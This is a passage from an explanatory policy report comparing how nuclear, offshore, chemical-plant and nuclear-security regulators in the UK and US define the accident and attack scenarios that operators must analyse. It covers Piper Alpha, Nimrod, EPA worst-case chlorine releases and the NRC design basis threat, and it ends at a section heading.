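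For each fault in the design basis, the operator works out the possible consequences, assuming the worst single failure in the protective equipment and the worst permitted state of maintenance. At high-hazard sites, it normally considers sequences as infrequent as 10⁻⁷ a year. ONR would therefore expect an operator to consider the loss of both cooling systems in the invented reactor described earlier (5 × 10⁻⁶ a year). The NRC's draft guidance could let an applicant omit that sequence.

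In the safety case, the operator must still show by other means that the risk from faults below the cut-off is as low as reasonably practicable. Operators of the most hazardous sites also carry out a severe accident analysis, partly because, as ONR acknowledges, the other analyses may be "incorrect or incomplete". They should not exclude an accident from this analysis just because it is unlikely. ONR observes that many different accidents tend to lead to a small number of severe conditions, such as hydrogen exploding inside the containment building. Equipment designed for those conditions can therefore help in an accident that nobody listed.

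### How inspectors challenge omissions

Inspectors sample the safety case rather than repeat the operator's search for hazards. They concentrate on the largest hazards and on anything new or uncertain. Unprotected faults are easy to spot in the fault schedule, a table listing each initiating fault with its frequency, possible consequences and protective equipment. To notice a fault that is missing from the table because nobody identified it, an inspector has to draw on other plants, past accidents and knowledge of the design.

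An inspector who thinks the operator has missed a fault can ask it to analyse the fault or justify leaving it out, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can refuse to let the next stage of work begin until the operator answers satisfactorily. ONR accepts an incomplete list at the start. In its *UK ABWR fault studies step 2 assessment executive summary*, which concerns a boiling water reactor designed in Japan, the inspector looked for an initial list of faults and a commitment to extend it as needed to meet British expectations.

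The 2014 edition has separate principles for particular hazards, including earthquakes, flooding and aircraft crashes. The 2026 draft replaces them with general principles, which ONR (2026) says is to avoid being unintentionally prescriptive. The change allows more freedom for unusual designs but leaves more to the inspector's judgement.

Under the draft, inspectors should also not seek further improvements once the estimated risk is below a "regulatory focus level", provided the estimate is credible. Omitting a fault from the list lowers the estimate, so inspectors need confidence in the list before they can rely on the estimate.

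### What design assessment settles before construction

A reactor designer can choose to ask the regulators for a Generic Design Assessment before anyone applies to build at a particular site. After a preparatory step, the regulators examine the fundamentals of the design in step 2 and the details in step 3. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, says that an early safety case consists mainly of intentions, claims and principles, and that fully developed evidence comes later.

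ONR can issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation if the assessment is broad and detailed enough and ONR is satisfied. According to *New nuclear power stations* (2025), this means the regulators consider that a station built to the design should be capable of meeting British standards. It is not permission to build, and the operator still needs a site licence and other consents.

The binding decision comes at a hold point, which the licensed operator cannot pass without ONR's agreement. According to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, ONR requires information equivalent to step 3 of the voluntary process, even from companies that skipped it, before releasing the hold point for safety-related construction. ONR therefore examines the faults while the operator can still change the design without rebuilding anything.

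A hold point resembles pre-approval in its timing and legal force, but ONR agrees to a stage of work based on the whole safety case and doesn't accept the fault list separately. The list can still change after ONR agrees, because the operator must keep the case up to date and review it periodically for as long as the site operates.

The government wants this system to move faster. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that a taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, called for a "radical reset" in November 2025 and made 47 recommendations. The taskforce found that the system favoured process over safe outcomes, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. ONR now aims to assess a design within two years and to have a single framework for reactor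 assessment by spring 2027. In June 2026 it replaced two safety case guides with one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says safety cases should once again be practical documents that operators use, instead of paperwork written mainly for the regulator.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Britain extended safety cases to oil platforms after a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people, including two rescuers. On 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate, a light liquid fuel, leaked from a temporary cover and exploded, disabling the control room and starting an oil fire. About twenty minutes later, the heat burst a pipeline carrying high-pressure gas from another platform. Most of the victims died from smoke.

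Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. The safety rules of the time prescribed equipment and procedures in detail. Cullen found that many imposed a particular solution instead of stating an objective, and that the rules had not kept up with technology. He also warned that companies could come to put compliance ahead of safety.

The fire walls on the Piper Alpha platform could hold back a fire but not an explosion. No rule required the operator, Occidental, to work out what would happen if an explosion broke the walls and disabled the control room, or if a gas pipeline then fed the fire. Onshore chemical plants already had to submit safety reports on their major hazards, but platforms did not. Occidental's managers had received a warning that a prolonged gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, but they considered such a fire too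 unlikely.

Prescriptive rules were only part of the problem. Cullen also found that Occidental managed maintenance permits badly, and that government inspections were too superficial to test the platform's safety. An inspector visited in June 1988 and missed the failings that the inquiry later found. Better enforcement of the existing rules might therefore have prevented the first explosion.

Cullen recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator. His central recommendation, as HSE summarises it, was that the operator or owner of every installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. He still prescribed some of what each case had to show, such as that a temporary refuge would protect workers from fire and smoke long enough for them to escape.

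### What acceptance means offshore

The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992, and Parliament has since replaced them twice. The current version, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (vLex, 2015), came into force on 19 July 2015. The safety case must demonstrate that the operator has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, has evaluated the risks, and has measures to control them.

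The definition of a major accident includes fires, explosions, loss of control of a well and serious structural damage. It also covers any other work-related event that kills or seriously injures five or more people. That category does not specify a cause, so the operator has to look for hazards that the regulations do not list.

An operator may not run an installation until the competent authority (HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly) has accepted its safety case. According to *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance for inspectors on the previous version of the rules, acceptance means that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case. It "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE interprets the duty to "demonstrate" as a duty to show, not to prove. It does not verify the information before accepting the case,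 so it treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious breach.

HSE can refuse a case because the operator missed a hazard. Under the same guidance, a case is deficient if weaknesses in identifying hazards or assessing risks are likely to invalidate the operator's decisions about managing those risks. Overlooking a minor hazard would probably not make a case deficient, but overlooking the chance that a gas pipeline could feed a fire probably would.

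The operator must notify HSE of a new platform's design well before it submits the safety case, and HSE may raise concerns. The operator must consider these concerns but need not agree with them. If it doesn't act on them, HSE may later refuse the safety case, when changing the design could cost far more.

The operator remains legally responsible for what happens after the regulator accepts its safety case and the hazards listed in it. It must follow the case, revise it when circumstances change, and comply with general safety law. In September 2003, two workers on Shell's Brent Bravo platform died when hydrocarbons escaped inside one of its hollow legs. The platform had an accepted safety case, as every platform in British waters must, but Shell pleaded guilty to safety offences and a Scottish court fined it £900,000.

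### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet with the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

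Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ supported the case without checking it properly.

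The hazard log included a fire in the part of the aircraft where this one probably started, but the analysts wrongly rated it improbable. Small pipe breaks had likewise been listed as a hazard before the Three Mile Island accident, but were wrongly analysed.

The Nimrod arrangement was also weaker than ONR's. The same ministry team managed the aircraft and accepted its safety case, and military aviation had no independent safety regulator until 2010. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against safety cases without an outside regulator than against the British nuclear or offshore systems. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them, and have the people who run the equipment write them. ONR's current guide for inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod case.

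### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method as well as its execution. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not. She prefers to start by asking how the system could cause an accident, early enough for the analysis to influence the design. She also objected that supporters had produced little evidence that safety cases work.

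If she is right, the scenario list is especially vulnerable. An analyst who already believes the system is safe has less reason to keep looking for new scenarios, and a shorter list makes the rest of the argument easier to write.

Supporters of safety cases generally accept that the bias exists but think good practice can control it. British regulators require operators to search for hazards before arguing that the plant is safe, so a proper safety case should already contain the analysis Leveson wants. Prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since a company can meet every requirement and assume that nothing else can go wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the safety-argument specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also recommends that authors and reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they resolved each one. Someone can also be assigned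 to argue that the system is unsafe.

These remedies depend on a reviewer who knows enough and is independent enough to object. The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, so the reviewer must also examine the evidence and be willing to reject the case.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that safety case regimes prevent major accidents is weak. No fire or explosion on a British platform since 1988 has killed people on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. Piper Alpha was the only disaster of its size in the first 21 years of offshore production in British waters, which began in 1967. HSE had accepted a safety case for every existing installation by November 1995. If disasters had continued at a rate of one every 21 years, the chance of none in the 31 years from then to 2026 would still have been e^(−31/21),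 or about 23%.

Other changes may also deserve some of the credit. Regulations adopted in 1989, before the safety case regime, required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines connected to platforms. This prescriptive rule directly targeted the kind of gas supply that destroyed Piper Alpha.

Smaller failures are common enough to give more information, but the evidence from them is mixed. Operators report fewer serious oil and gas leaks than in the 1990s, although production has fallen and equipment has changed too. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found widespread shortcomings in how operators maintained safety-critical equipment. All of those installations needed accepted safety cases, so acceptance was a poor predictor of the plant's later condition.

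Research on safety cases relies heavily on experts' opinions. For the NASA report *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They collected evidence for and against seven claimed benefits, but such a review can't show whether accidents became less frequent.

The evidence for Leveson's preferred approach has the same limitation. She has pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE, but this is a single programme with nothing to compare it with. A better test would compare similar plants under the two kinds of regime. This is difficult offshore because countries differ in the age of their equipment, working conditions and accident reporting.

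## US chemical plants: a prescribed worst case and alternatives chosen by the plant

American chemical plants are regulated under a mix of these two systems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes one severe accident that every plant must analyse, and most plants must also choose some milder accidents to analyse. Both requirements come from the Risk Management Program, which EPA created in 1996 under the Clean Air Act. The program covers more than 11,000 facilities, including refineries, waterworks and refrigerated warehouses.

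The program's rules, 40 CFR Part 68, apply to a facility that holds more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine. The facility must send EPA a risk management plan describing its accident scenarios, its accidents over the past five years and its prevention measures. EPA can audit the plan and demand corrections, but the facility does not need EPA's approval before it operates.

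A reactor must be able to withstand its design basis accidents, whereas a chemical plant only has to estimate how far the effects of its worst-case accident would reach and report that distance. Local authorities can use the estimate to plan for emergencies.

### The prescribed worst case

For a toxic gas, the calculation starts with the largest amount that the plant keeps in any one vessel or pipe. A plant with procedures that keep a tank no more than half full may count half the tank. The plant must then assume that the vessel or pipe fails and that all the gas escapes at ground level within ten minutes. It does not have to identify a cause. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), a chapter of guidance for warehouses, does not allow a plant to argue that the accident is too unlikely to consider.

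EPA also prescribes the weather that a plant must assume: a wind of 1.5 metres a second, about walking pace, and atmospheric stability class F, the most stable of the six classes in common use. Class F is typical of clear nights with little wind, when the air mixes poorly and gas stays near the ground and thins out slowly. A plant may assume stronger wind or less stable air only if local records show that those conditions held at all times over the previous three years.

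The plant may count passive safeguards, which work without power or a signal, such as a building or a wall around the tank. It cannot count active safeguards, such as sprinklers and remotely operated valves. Active safeguards can fail to start, and the accident itself may disable them.

The result is the distance at which the gas has thinned to a set concentration. For many substances this concentration, called the endpoint, is the highest that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting harm. For chlorine it is about three parts per million.

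According to EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009), the agency defined the worst case itself to simplify the analysis and make the results comparable. Two plants with identical tanks must make the same assumptions about them, even if one plant has a better safety record.

### A rail car of chlorine

A large rail tank car holds 90 tons of chlorine, or 180,000 pounds. If a plant uses one for storage, its worst case is a release of 18,000 pounds a minute for ten minutes. EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration provide a free program, RMP*Comp, that calculates the distance. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a blog, published its results for four sizes of chlorine container:

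| Chlorine in the container | Release rate (pounds a minute) | Worst-case distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 tons | 18,000 | More than 25 |
| 17 tons | 3,400 | 11 |
| 1 ton | 200 | 3 |
| 150 pounds | 15 | 0.8 |

EPA's tables stop at 25 miles, and the agency regards any distance beyond about 6 to 10 miles as a very coarse estimate, because almost no experiments or accidents have provided data that far out. Gas moving at 1.5 metres a second takes about seven and a half hours to travel 25 miles. The wind and the stability of the air would have to stay the same throughout, but EPA says this combination of conditions is rare and unlikely to last long.

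The choice of model also affects the distance. The blog compared EPA's figures with those in two editions of Pamphlet 74, the Chlorine Institute's guidance for its industry. For 90 tons of chlorine and a concentration of three parts per million, the fourth edition gave about 42 miles and the sixth about a third of a mile. That is more than a hundredfold difference, though the editions may have assumed different conditions. EPA lets plants use other models that meet its conditions, so two plants with identical tanks can report different distances. Anyone comparing their plans has to check which model each plant used.

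In January 2005, a train collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, tore open a 90-ton chlorine car. About 60 tons escaped, nine people died, and officials evacuated some 5,400 people from within a mile of the wreck. Chlorine can injure people much farther away than it kills them, so the accident does not disprove the longer distances, but it suggests that 25 miles is a poor prediction of the effects of a typical large release.

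The Risk Management Program did not cover that car because it was in transit. A car connected to a plant for unloading counts as part of the plant. Other cases are less clear, and Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* notes that EPA's latest proposal leaves open which storage counts as part of transport.

### How plants choose the alternatives

An alternative release scenario must be more likely than the worst case and must still reach the endpoint outside the site, unless no such scenario exists. The plant chooses the scenario within those limits. The regulation's suggested scenarios include a split hose, a leaking pipe and an overfilled tank, and plants must also consider their own accident history and hazard analysis.

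For an alternative scenario, the plant may assume typical local weather. EPA's guidance uses a wind of 3 metres a second and stability class D, in which the air mixes more than in the worst case, so the gas thins out sooner. The plant may also count active safeguards that would survive the event and still work.

Suppose the hose that unloads the 90-ton car splits and chlorine escapes at 200 pounds a minute. An automatic valve closes after ten minutes, when one ton has escaped. The worst case for a one-ton container is the same release, and it reaches 3 miles. In the milder weather, the gas would travel less than that. Without the valve, a leak at that rate could continue for 15 hours.

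The plant could instead choose a pinhole leak of 15 pounds a minute, stopped after the same ten minutes. By the same reasoning, the gas would travel less than 0.8 miles. If it still crossed the site boundary, either leak would satisfy the rule, although the hose leak would release more than thirteen times as much chlorine. EPA does not require the plant to choose the most damaging of the likely accidents, and the rule sets no minimum frequency for an alternative. A manager who expects neighbours or reporters to read the plan has an obvious reason to choose the pinhole.

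Local authorities can narrow this freedom. Contra Costa County in California, which has several refineries, issued guidance recommending values for modelling choices that EPA and the state had left open. Contra Costa Health's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* says the guidance should also reflect what the community and its emergency services need to know.

The alternative scenarios are more useful than the worst case for planning an emergency response. A fire department is much more likely to face a split hose than the instant failure of a whole tank, and it can learn from the analysis how much extra time it would have if a valve worked. The worst case gives planners an outer limit that no plant can shorten by claiming its valves are reliable.

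### The number of scenarios

EPA asks for few scenarios. If nobody lives or works within the worst-case distance of a process, and the process meets some other conditions, the plant needs only the worst case. All other plants must report:

- one worst case to represent all their toxic substances, and one for all their flammable substances;
- one alternative for each toxic substance, and one for all the flammable substances together.

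A plant with chlorine, ammonia and a flammable gas would therefore normally report five scenarios. It must add another worst case if an accident elsewhere on the site could affect different people, for example because the plant has tanks at opposite ends.

The plant must review the analysis at least every five years. If a change at the site could double or halve a reported distance, the plant has six months to revise the analysis and submit a new plan. This trigger is easy to apply because the plant can compare the new distance with the one it already reported.

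### What the scenarios leave out

The prescribed worst case involves only one vessel, so a worse accident is possible. EPA's warehouse guidance gives 100 to 200 cylinders, each holding 150 pounds, as a likely stock of sulphur dioxide. The worst case is a release from one cylinder, which would reach 0.7 miles at a rural site, but a fire could damage many cylinders at once. EPA admits that a warehouse may be able to think of larger releases and recommends treating credible ones as alternative scenarios.

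Limiting the worst case to one vessel also rewards plants for dividing their stock. A waterworks that replaced its 90-ton rail car with one-ton containers would cut its reported distance from more than 25 miles to 3. The largest single release would be much smaller, which is a gain, but the waterworks might still hold 90 tons in total. Workers would also connect and disconnect containers far more often, so small leaks could become more common.

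A plant has to model each substance only for the hazard that put it on EPA's list. Ammonia is listed as a toxic substance, so the plant models a toxic cloud and not an explosion. EPA expects the plant to consider the other hazards in its hazard review, which covers the whole process. The reported scenarios therefore cover only a few of the dangers the plant should have examined.

Substances missing from the list are a larger gap. In 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The company had filed a plan for its ammonia, but EPA does not list ammonium nitrate.

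The worst case also gives almost no information about likelihood. The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* reports an estimate that 177 million Americans live in the "vulnerability zones" of such facilities. These zones are usually circles whose radius is the worst-case distance, but the gas from a single release drifts downwind and would miss most of the circle. The same article cites the environmental law group Earthjustice for a figure of 90 deaths and more than 19,000 injuries from incidents at these facilities between 2004 and 2020, or about five deaths a year. Neither figure can replace the other, since a single release in a city could kill more people than those 17 years of incidents did.

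Even with these gaps, there is a good case for combining a small prescribed core with alternatives chosen by the plant. The core takes little work to analyse, and a plant cannot leave it out by calling it improbable, as Occidental's managers did with a prolonged gas fire on Piper Alpha. The alternatives cover site details that no national rule could anticipate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines prescribed and chosen risks in a similar way. But EPA can use so few scenarios because it does not treat them as proof that a plant is safe. A safety case built on the same five scenarios would have to claim that they were complete, and nothing in the program supports that claim.

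### The dispute over publishing the scenarios

The 1996 rules required public access to the plans. Supporters wanted residents to know what was stored near them, and hoped that publicity would push companies to keep smaller stocks. As the first deadline for plans approached in 1999, security agencies and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database on the internet would help terrorists choose targets. An attacker could use the same worst-case information that is useful to residents to rank thousands of plants by distance and population.

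Congress responded that year with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that this law restricted public access to the part of each plan that analyses consequences outside the site. Under rules adopted in 2000, people can read that part on paper in federal reading rooms. They may take notes but not make copies, and each month they can look up only a limited number of facilities outside their own area. The NRC is stricter and keeps secret the details of the attackers that nuclear sites must be able to defend against.

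The compromise makes it hard to copy the whole database, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether plants are choosing mild alternative scenarios. Comparing the chlorine scenarios of 500 waterworks would take a researcher years of visits. EPA and local emergency planners can still see the scenarios, so most of the checking is left to them.

### The 2024 amendments and the proposed reversal

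EPA added to the duties surrounding the scenarios in January 2017, withdrew most of the additions in 2019, and restored and expanded them in March 2024. The 2024 amendments require some plants to study safer technologies and hire outside auditors. They also require plants to consider natural hazards, including the effects of climate change, in their hazard analyses, and to give the public information about chemical hazards on request.

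EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February, would reverse much of this. Only new processes in the program's strictest tier would need a study of safer technologies. EPA would either abolish outside audits or limit them to plants with two reportable accidents in five years. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), the agency would also remove the map from its public database and limit searches to county or facility name. The database would contain the plans without their analysis of off-site consequences.

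The provisions in dispute leave the worst case unchanged. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still showed the ten-minute release in February 2026. The proposal could affect which hazards plants identify themselves, because it would remove the explicit duty to evaluate natural hazards. Holland & Knight report that, according to EPA, natural hazards contributed to only about 3% of reportable accidents. That is a weak reason to drop the duty, because a flood or hurricane can disable several safeguards at once and a count of accidents does not measure their severity.

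EPA also argues that the program worked well enough before 2024, because reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. That 45% drop is probably too large to be chance, but the two figures aren't enough to tell whether the program caused it, and they are weak evidence about rare disasters. The American Chemistry Council, which represents the industry, supports the proposal and reports that its members had 22% fewer unplanned releases in 2024 than in 2017. Workers' and environmental groups oppose it, citing recent accidents and the number of people who live near these plants.

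The comment period on the proposal closed in May. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said in August that a final rule was expected later in the year, but none had appeared by early December. Unless EPA changes the rules or the dates first, plants must comply with most of the 2024 amendments by 10 May 2027.

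## The design basis threat: attackers defined by the US nuclear regulator

The design basis threat is the NRC's description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defend against, including their numbers, skills and weapons. It is separate from the accident lists used in licensing American reactors, which cover unintended failures.

The NRC prescribes the attacker, and each company decides how to defend its reactor, including where to put guards, barriers and cameras. Before a company can operate a reactor, it must write a security plan explaining how it would stop that attacker, and the NRC must approve the plan.

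### What the public can read

The public description takes up about a page of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. It has one version for sabotage and another, almost identical, for the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. In the wording of July 2026, the saboteurs have:

- military training, a willingness to kill and die, and enough knowledge to find the equipment they need to destroy;
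- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, all carried by hand;
- help from an insider, who might supply information, disable alarms or join the attack;
- vehicles or boats for transport.

The attackers may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many. The site must also prepare for a bomb in a land vehicle or boat, an insider threat, and "a cyber attack". The description doesn't specify the cyber attacker's skills, resources or methods, although other parts of the NRC's security rules cover cybersecurity.

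The NRC keeps secret the number of attackers, their exact weapons, the weight each can carry and the size of the vehicle bomb. It treats these details, along with security plans and the results of mock attacks, as "safeguards information", which the law allows it to withhold. The public can therefore learn that a plant must withstand a truck bomb, but not whether it could withstand one as large as the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, which was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT.

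The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the secret figures describe the attack the NRC thinks plants must be ready for if the public is to have adequate protection. This is not the worst attack the NRC can imagine.

### Mock attacks

The NRC has tested defences with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. A trained team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of components whose destruction would cause a significant release of radiation. The team may use only the weapons, tactics and number of attackers specified in the design basis threat. In 2004 the NRC began testing each site every three years instead of every eight.

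GAO staff watched three of these inspections at two sites. At one site, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, though it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The company spent another $37 million on security over the next six months and then defended the site successfully. Every site needed an approved security plan, so approval did not guarantee that a plan would work.

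The exercises can also expose gaps in the operator's analysis. At one site, the operator had left the control room, the spent fuel pool and a backup shutdown panel off its list of targets, and the NRC made it redo the list. Even when a regulator specifies the attacker, someone has to work out everything the attacker might destroy.

A mock attack is easier to defend against than a real one, partly because the guards know the date weeks ahead. During a safety check, GAO staff saw an employee make gestures that may have revealed that evening's targets. The exercises also reveal little about attacks beyond the design basis threat, although the NRC approved a voluntary option to test such attacks at sites that had done well.

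On 3 April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. After that, the operator will conduct one exercise while NRC staff observe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). NRC staff had recommended two exercises, with an option for operators to help develop the scenarios. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) expects the revised inspection programme as a whole to need about half the previous resources, and says it will focus on what matters most to security.

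In June 2026 the NRC also proposed to replace many detailed security requirements with performance-based rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Chairman Nieh said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could use the new flexibility to weaken their defences dramatically. Performance-based rules need a demanding test of performance, so this is a poor time to put operators in charge of the main test.

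### Attacks left to the government

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), a rule dating from 1967, does not require a reactor's designer to protect it against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The original concern behind the rule was that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. A federal court upheld the rule in 1968, accepting that it was impractical for companies to build reactors that could resist every modern weapon and that such attacks were a matter for national defence.

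Terrorists could count as an "other person", so the nuclear industry argued that the rule also excused it from defending against truck bombs. The NRC disagreed in 1994, because a company can build a vehicle barrier but cannot be expected to stop a missile. In 2007 it explained that it considers what attackers can do, not who they are or who sponsors them. A site must defend itself against any attack that a private security force could reasonably be expected to resist, including an attack by a small armed team sent by a foreign government.

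The design basis threat rule can leave out a likely and devastating attack because guards could not stop it, whereas accident rules usually leave out events because they are rare or do little harm. Responsibility for the excluded attack then passes to others, such as the armed forces, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. This protects the public only if those bodies can stop the attack, which the operator's security plan cannot show.

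### How the list grew

The first design basis threat, adopted in 1977, covered people with hand-held weapons who might have inside information. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued secret orders to operators in February 2002 and in January and April 2003. The April 2003 order raised the number of attackers that plants had to defend against, expanded their weapons and increased the size of the vehicle bomb. Plants had until 29 October 2004 to put new security plans into effect. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, put the cost of all security improvements since the attacks at more than $1.2 billion.

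Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian group, sued because the NRC had changed the design basis threat without following rulemaking procedures. They withdrew the suit when the NRC agreed to follow them. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the threat within 18 months of starting and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and threats from water and air. The proposed changes included several teams attacking from different directions and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The final rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, followed in March 2007. It turned requirements similar to the April 2003 orders into general law and drew on what the NRC had learned from those orders.

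The secret revision came 19 months after the attacks, and the public rule came five and a half years after them. The regulator took much longer to add station blackout and failure to shut down to the reactor rules. Orders let a regulator act quickly, but they give outsiders no chance to comment before they take effect.

### The weapons the NRC dropped

NRC staff studied intelligence reports to decide which weapons attackers might use. They excluded weapons more typical of a foreign army, then considered who had used the others, how often, and against what kinds of target. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the industry, state governments and federal agencies for comment.

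The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons, and the assumption that an insider might join the fighting. It estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site between $1 million and $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year after that. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons, but kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and another, although the staff had found that terrorists could plausibly use either against an American plant.

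The industry got some of what it wanted, but the violent insider stayed on the list. The institute had estimated that defending against one would cost up to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. The commissioners added that background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations could make such an insider less likely.

GAO concluded that the process made it appear that the NRC had based changes on what the industry thought reasonable rather than on the terrorist threat. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what private guards can reasonably do, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria. The document recording their decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons. One commissioner thought the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another wanted to know whether guards could reasonably defend against them, and a third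 would have kept them.

The NRC replied that its staff had made the changes after further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. It said it had consulted the industry while still assessing the threat only to save time after September 2001, and had since returned to completing the assessment first. It also denied that the decisions were arbitrary, arguing that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement and that their voting records explained their reasons.

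According to GAO, the NRC staff adopted changes the industry had recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. The Energy Department, which protects comparable sites against sabotage, kept several weapons in its own design basis threat that the NRC left out. The department was defending government facilities, though, so it did not have to decide how much to demand of private owners. These findings are good grounds for suspecting that the industry changed the staff's minds, but they do not prove it.

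The NRC later gave a different branch responsibility for initially evaluating industry comments, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. This protects the intelligence analysts from pressure, but the final list still combines a judgement about what attackers might do with one about what companies can be asked to stop. During the 2003 debate, one commissioner suggested keeping the larger vehicle bomb and exempting sites without enough land for barriers. That would have been better, because the NRC would have had to record which sites lacked protection against a threat it took seriously.

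### Aircraft and *Public Citizen v. NRC*

The NRC has never included attacks by aircraft in the design basis threat. In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned it to add them and to require "beamhenge" shields, frames of steel beams and cables around the most important buildings. The attorneys general of seven states supported the petition.

In its 2007 rule, the NRC refused to include aircraft attacks in the design basis threat. It reasoned that guards cannot shoot down an airliner, so preventing such attacks is a job for the federal government. It also said that measures it had ordered since 2002 would limit the damage if an aircraft hit a plant. Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and New York State challenged the decision in court.

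In July 2009, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. The judges reviewed whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or contrary to law, not whether the plants would survive a crash. The majority compared an airliner to a missile because a crash leaves no attackers for guards to fight. The majority reasoned that Congress had told the NRC only to "consider" air-based threats, and that relying on other agencies to address a risk was not the same as ignoring it. The court also allowed the NRC to rely on secret information.

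Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on the issue of aircraft attacks. The studies in the record had found that some nuclear facilities might not withstand an airliner crash, but the NRC had not mentioned those studies. It relied instead on its own, which it had not offered to show the judges even in private. Thomas also asked why the NRC required barriers against truck bombs but would not even consider them against aircraft.

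The majority answered that the NRC has to consider barriers only after it has put a threat on the list. But a steel shield works without a guard, so the limits of a guard force are a poor reason not to consider one. The decision shows how much can depend on the test for including a scenario. Because the NRC defined the threat by what guards could fight, it could leave out aircraft without comparing the cost of a shield with the damage it might prevent.

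The NRC addressed aircraft outside the design basis threat. In February 2009 it announced a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess whether their plants could avoid or limit the effects of a large airliner's impact. The NRC treats such a crash as a beyond design basis event, as it does station blackout. A regulator can therefore leave a scenario out of one list and still require someone to analyse it.

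### An opponent who looks for the gap

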